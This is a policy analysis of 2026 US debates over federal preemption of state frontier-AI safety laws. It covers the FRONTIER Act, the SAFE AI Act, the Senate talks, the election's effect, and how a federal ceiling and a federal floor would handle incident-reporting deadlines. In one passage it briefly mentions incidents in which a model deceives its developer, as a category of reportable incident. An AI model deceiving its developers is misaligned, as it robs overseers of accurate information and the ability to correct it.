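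He was more worried about Congress blocking laws that states had not yet written. SB 53 and its successors were meant to be a beginning, and he expected more capable models to make stronger laws politically possible between 2027 and 2029. States have also passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has. If Congress blocked new state laws and then failed to update its own rules, a framework designed for the models of 2026 could last indefinitely.

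Bullock said he would accept a one-to-one trade, in which Congress replaced state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports with federal rules on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act came close to that. In *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, he called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he noted remaining flaws.

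But the July bill made the risk of outdated rules worse in the three areas it covers, because its override of state law is permanent, while June's broader override would have expired. If the federal incident-reporting rules proved too weak in 2031, no state could strengthen them. In June, Trahan had defended the expiry date as the way to make Congress correct its mistakes, and the statements released with the FRONTIER Act do not explain why it was dropped. A narrower override has less need of an expiry date, but her argument still applies. The under secretary could reduce the risk by updating the rules for safety frameworks. But the bill lets that official raise but not lower the computing and spending thresholds, so federal officials could not extend it to smaller models that proved dangerous.

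Parshall identified another way the trade could fail. Nothing in the bill makes its ban on state rules depend on the federal duties. If a court struck down the requirement to publish risk assessments under the First Amendment, as companies might ask a court to do with SB 53, the ban could remain. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence to the bill.

### Preemption first, audits later

ARI's main objection to the FRONTIER Act was about timing. Its president, Brad Carson, said that the market for outside assessors would take years to set up, while preemption would take effect immediately. The bill's text supports him, because the clause on state laws has no starting date and most of the federal duties do. If the president had signed the bill on 1 January 2027, the schedule would be:

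- 1 January 2027: the ban on state obligations takes effect, and developers must publish federal transparency reports when they release new models;
- 30 June 2027: the under secretary must have written the rules for safety frameworks and assessors, and opened a channel for incident reports;
- 1 January 2028: large developers must have published frameworks, registered and hired compliance auditors;
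- one year after the first suitable assessor gets a license: the very largest developers must have hired an assessor.

The bill sets no deadline for licensing the first assessor. Even if one qualified on the day the rules were due, developers could wait until the middle of 2028.

The gap in duties that already exist is more serious than the delay in assessors that ARI emphasized. No state requires anyone to judge whether a safety framework is adequate, and Illinois's first compliance audits are not due until 2028, so the public would not lose either check while waiting for the assessors. But if the clause covers existing laws, a large developer could ignore its own safety framework for most of 2027 without breaking any frontier-AI law. For up to six months it would also have no federal channel for reporting stolen weights, although it would still have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours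 if lives were in imminent danger. Companies would probably leave their frameworks online, and states could still sue under general consumer-protection laws, but those were the only safeguards before SB 53.

OpenAI's own proposal for federal regulation has the same problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the company had worked out preemption in far more detail than the methods, thresholds and assessor organizations the federal system would need.

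The sponsors' general answer was that they would preempt state law only where they set a strong federal standard, and that state attorneys general could enforce that standard. Neither point addresses the months before the standard applies. When they introduced the bill, the sponsors stressed clear national rules and did not mention this gap. California's argument about "new" obligations could close the gap by keeping SB 53 in force, but the sponsors could hardly rely on that reading when their stated aim was to replace SB 53.

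The sponsors had more success answering the complaint that the June draft was too broad. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed that draft because it would stop states from adopting even light rules on AI transparency and evaluation. After the sponsors limited the preemption clause to catastrophic risk, the group called the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)", according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. Trahan's office presented this as proof that the sponsors had listened, which seems fair. But this change narrowed the range of state laws at risk and did not address the delay.

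The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which also praised the bill, asked Congress to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. The sponsors would give up little by agreeing, because developers would keep following the state laws for another year or so and would then still get a single national standard.

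## July to December 2026: Senate talks, the election and bills that keep stronger state laws

While Obernolte and Trahan were finishing the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026, Republican senators were working on their own bills to override state AI laws. None of the Senate bills had reached a committee vote when Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Trahan then changed her position to support letting states keep stronger rules, and three other House members proposed a bill that would allow this.

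### Blackburn's package and the cancelled vote

Marsha Blackburn had turned against the 2025 moratorium because she wanted Congress to protect children and artists first. A year later she offered a single package that combined preemption of state AI laws with the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, which covers AI copies of people's voices and likenesses (Duball, 2026, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*). The Senate had passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 in 2024, but it died in the House.

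Trump met Blackburn and Ted Cruz on 20 July but did not give the package his final endorsement. The House had its own version of the children's bill, without the duty of care that the Senate's version placed on online companies. As of 21 July, Duball counted only 33 working days left in the year when both chambers would be in session. Blackburn was also leaving the Senate to run for governor of Tennessee. As governor, she might support the kind of state bill her package was meant to restrain.

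Cruz had been considering 29 July for a markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Stan reported that Cruz cancelled the markup planned before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

### The bill that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar tried to write

By September, Cruz was negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They had not published any text by mid-September, so the known terms come from Senate aides and others who spoke to Reuters.

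The draft would have imposed a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators were also debating whether the commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

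A duty of care would require much more of developers than SB 53 does. Under the Senate draft, the commerce secretary might have asked xAI what precautions the general statements in its framework referred to, and those precautions would have had to be reasonable as well as honestly described. The draft's power to block releases also seems broader than the one in the July FRONTIER Act, which applies only when a catastrophic risk is imminent.

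In return, the draft would have overridden state AI laws, and its value to the public depended heavily on which ones. If it overrode only SB 53 and the laws modeled on it, a stronger federal duty would have replaced state disclosure rules. If it also overrode laws on chatbots and deepfakes, it would have drawn renewed opposition from the governors, attorneys general and child-safety groups who defeated the 2025 moratorium.

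The talks seemed close to success on 10 September, when *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. The next morning, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had posted her concerns on X. Gold still thought the bill was the most likely route to action that year.

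Much of the disagreement was about who should do the testing. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) takes a similar view in its principles for a federal law. It argues that the government has to provide independent checks at first, because no private market for them exists yet, and could gradually hand over the work if one develops. A federal testing body with a $15 million budget is poorly equipped for this. But the alternative was to rely on private assessors that did not yet exist, which was the weakness ARI had already found in the FRONTIER Act.

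The talks were at a standstill on 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said the two parties had not agreed on the bill, so "any markup would have to be during a lame duck", the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress.

Cruz reportedly also blocked a separate bill in September that would have created an AI Safety Board. A voluntary accord signed at about the same time was no substitute for either bill, because such an accord cannot bind a company that refuses to sign it or displace a state law.

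### The election and the money behind it

Democrats will control both the House and the Senate from January 2027. Smith (2026) acknowledges in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, so the result is weak evidence of what voters think of preemption. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, and Smith links the fall to the new political situation. Safety frameworks and incident reports are unlikely to have worried investors, because they cost a large developer a tiny share of its revenue. Limits on data centers, which Smith also discusses, would threaten the companies' growth much more directly.

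AI companies and their investors tried to make the election about preemption. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It wanted one national framework in place of state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action. The group, led partly by ARI's Brad Carson, opposed overriding state laws without strong federal safeguards. These early pledges and gifts differ from what the committees and their allies had spent by November.

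In June an advertising campaign urged Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, according to Roll Call. She still supported preemption at the time, and released her draft with Obernolte that month.

### Two outlines on 19 November

Sixteen days after the election, Trahan published a summary of her updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to her press release, carried by Targeted News Service. The July bill would have stopped states from adding duties in three areas, even stricter ones. The revision would override weaker state rules but keep more protective ones.

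The election probably explains much of the change. In the summer, Trahan needed Republican leaders' help to get a bill through the House, and they would give it only if the bill overrode state law. From January, her own party will decide which bills reach a vote. She sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, one of the two committees that received the July bill.

Obernolte is not known to have endorsed the revision. He had sponsored the July bill as a single national framework, and making it a federal floor would give up the part Republicans had wanted most. Without him or another Republican sponsor, Trahan's bill would no longer be bipartisan.

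The other outline, for the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, already had a Republican behind it, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who published it with Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The outline also includes civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

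Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy said it would leave room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Utah's governor and attorney general, both Republicans, had opposed the 2025 attempts to block state AI laws, which makes her support less surprising. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking expert advice on the text and working with the committees responsible.

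### One stolen model under a ceiling and a floor

Suppose Congress requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours, and Massachusetts passes a law requiring a report within 24 hours. A company discovers a theft at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027.

Under a federal ceiling, the company has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to tell the federal government, and Massachusetts cannot punish it for missing the state's Tuesday deadline. Under a federal floor, the company must also tell Massachusetts by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. It would probably send both reports on Tuesday, so the state's 24-hour rule would speed up the federal report too.

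The same choice would affect the deadlines that states already have:

| State deadline | 72-hour federal ceiling | 72-hour federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (imagined Massachusetts law) | Displaced | Stays in force |
| 72 hours (New York and Illinois) | Displaced, unless Congress allows identical state rules | Depends on how the bill treats equal rules |
| 15 days (California) | Displaced | Displaced, because it is weaker |

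A ceiling could still let states enforce the federal rules. The July bill allowed state attorneys general who opted in to sue developers for breaking those rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Massachusetts could then punish a company that reported on Friday, after the federal deadline, but not one that waited until Thursday morning.

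Deadlines, such as 24 and 72 hours, are easier to compare than whole laws. SB 53 gives developers longer to report incidents than the July bill would, and it covers the theft of model weights only if somebody is hurt, but it protects whistleblowers and the July bill does not. If a judge had to decide whether SB 53 as a whole was more protective, California might lose its whistleblower rules or keep its slower deadline. A well-drafted floor would compare the laws one requirement at a time, so California would keep its whistleblower rules but not its slower deadline.

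Under that method, a developer would have to work out which parts of each state's law still applied, and it could not be sure until a court or an agency agreed. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by naming an official to publish the answer for each state, but companies and states would then dispute that official's decisions.

### What a floor would cost companies and its sponsors

The simplest objection to a federal floor is that it leaves the patchwork of state laws in place. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute raised it against a frontier-AI proposal that Senator Cantwell had put forward by early October. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) argued that a federal law could help both consumers and companies, but only as "a unifying, preemptive statute". He thought experience with other digital technologies had already shown that a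 patchwork is costly, confusing and self-defeating.

Duplicated paperwork under the three current frontier laws costs too little to support that argument much. Londoño's warning is stronger as a prediction, because a federal floor would let California, New York and any other state demand its own yearly audit. Congress could prevent most of that expense by requiring states to accept a single audit report, while leaving them free to set stricter rules on other subjects.

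The political objection is harder to answer. As the Institute for Security and Technology described it in June, OpenAI's plan for "reverse federalism" was for Congress to write the main state laws into federal law and then preempt the states. A floor does only the first. Developers would take on new federal duties, and perhaps face an official who could suspend their models, while still having to follow any stricter state rules. Companies that wanted preemption seem to have little reason to spend money or political favors on such a bill.

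Some Democrats also want uniform rules. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the July bill, had praised it for offering uniform standards in place of a fifty-state patchwork, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. If members like Peters did not support a federal floor that keeps stronger state laws, it would lose votes among the Democrats expected to pass it.

The June export controls would still give companies a reason to want a federal law. The SAFE AI sponsors promise "due process" along with federal oversight, and a statute that required officials to give reasons for their orders and defend them before a judge would protect developers from another improvised order, even if it displaced no state law. That protection may not be enough to win companies' support, especially if the same bill makes such orders easier to issue.

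A floor would also face less opposition from critics of preemption, because it would remove only weaker state rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast, and many of the groups that signed letters against the June draft objected mainly to what it would take from the states. But a bill would still need enough supporters to pass the Senate, which usually takes 60 votes.

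### Why it matters that states can go further

The best reason for a floor is that nobody drafting a law in 2026 knows what models will be able to do in 2029. A floor lets one state correct a mistake in the federal rules that, under a ceiling, would stay in force everywhere until Congress corrected it. Other states may then benefit without passing anything, because developers usually protect a model the same way nationwide.

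The first year of these laws supports this. Within eight months of SB 53 taking effect, the Hugging Face attack had exposed a gap in the law's definition of a critical safety incident. The sponsors of the federal bill left incidents in which a model deceives its developer out of their June draft, then put them back in their July bill. If Congress had enacted the June draft with a permanent ceiling, states could not have covered those incidents themselves.

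Jacobs says that the SAFE AI Act would adapt as the technology changes. An agency with the power to update rules would make a federal ceiling less rigid and could do some of what states do under a federal floor. But the agency's leaders would have to want to act, and Bullock saw little interest in AI safety from the commerce secretary in 2026. States led by people with different priorities provide some protection against such neglect.

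A ceiling could also be temporary or conditional. The June draft's override would have ended after three years, which would have limited the damage from any mistake, though three years is a long time given how fast AI models have improved. In its principles, ARI accepts narrow preemption if it comes with conditions. In June the Institute for Law & AI published the view that a bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". People who care about strict safety rules can therefore disagree about whether federal law should be only a floor. Some would give up stronger state laws for a good federal law if it was real and already working.

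Kesari's findings on data-breach laws also support leaving states some room, although one of the provisions that states added seemed to make things worse. A federal floor has the real drawback of allowing bad additions as well as good ones, but a state can repeal its own mistake without waiting for Congress, as it would have to if the mistake were in federal law.

### The position in early December 2026

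No federal statute overrides the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. In October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed these as the three states that had enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models. California's SB 53 is in force, and the New York and Illinois laws begin to apply on 1 January 2027.

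The current Congress ends at noon on 3 January. Bills that it has not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to introduce them again. The main measures stand as follows:

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | After 3 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Unaffected |
| RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, starting 1 January 2027 | Unaffected |
| Trump's December 2025 order | In effect, but cannot override state law | Stays until a president revokes it |
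| July FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In two House committees | Lapses |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Summary published, full text promised | Needs introduction in the new Congress |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline published, text in preparation | Needs introduction in the new Congress |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune's draft | No agreed bill known | Would have to start again |

The U.S. House referred H.R. 9925 to two committees on the day it was introduced, and neither is known to have voted on it since. No year-end bill is known to override state AI laws. Republican leaders could still try to pass an override before 3 January, while they hold both chambers, but an ordinary bill would need Democratic votes in the Senate. Democrats have little reason to supply them a few weeks before taking control.

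From January, Trump and Democratic leaders in Congress will each be able to block the other side's bills. Trump has asked for a single federal standard since 2025 and can veto a bill that leaves stronger state laws in place. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would need many Republican votes to reach those numbers. Trump cannot get a federal ceiling on state laws unless Democratic leaders allow a vote on it.

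A deadlock or a veto of a federal floor would leave SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 unchanged, so supporters of those laws can wait longer than companies that want to be rid of them. But there would still be no federal minimum, no federal power to suspend a dangerous model under clear rules, and no duty to report stolen weights before someone is hurt. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks the new Congress could also produce a federal standard. If Trump signed it, a floor would set a federal standard and keep stronger state laws in place.
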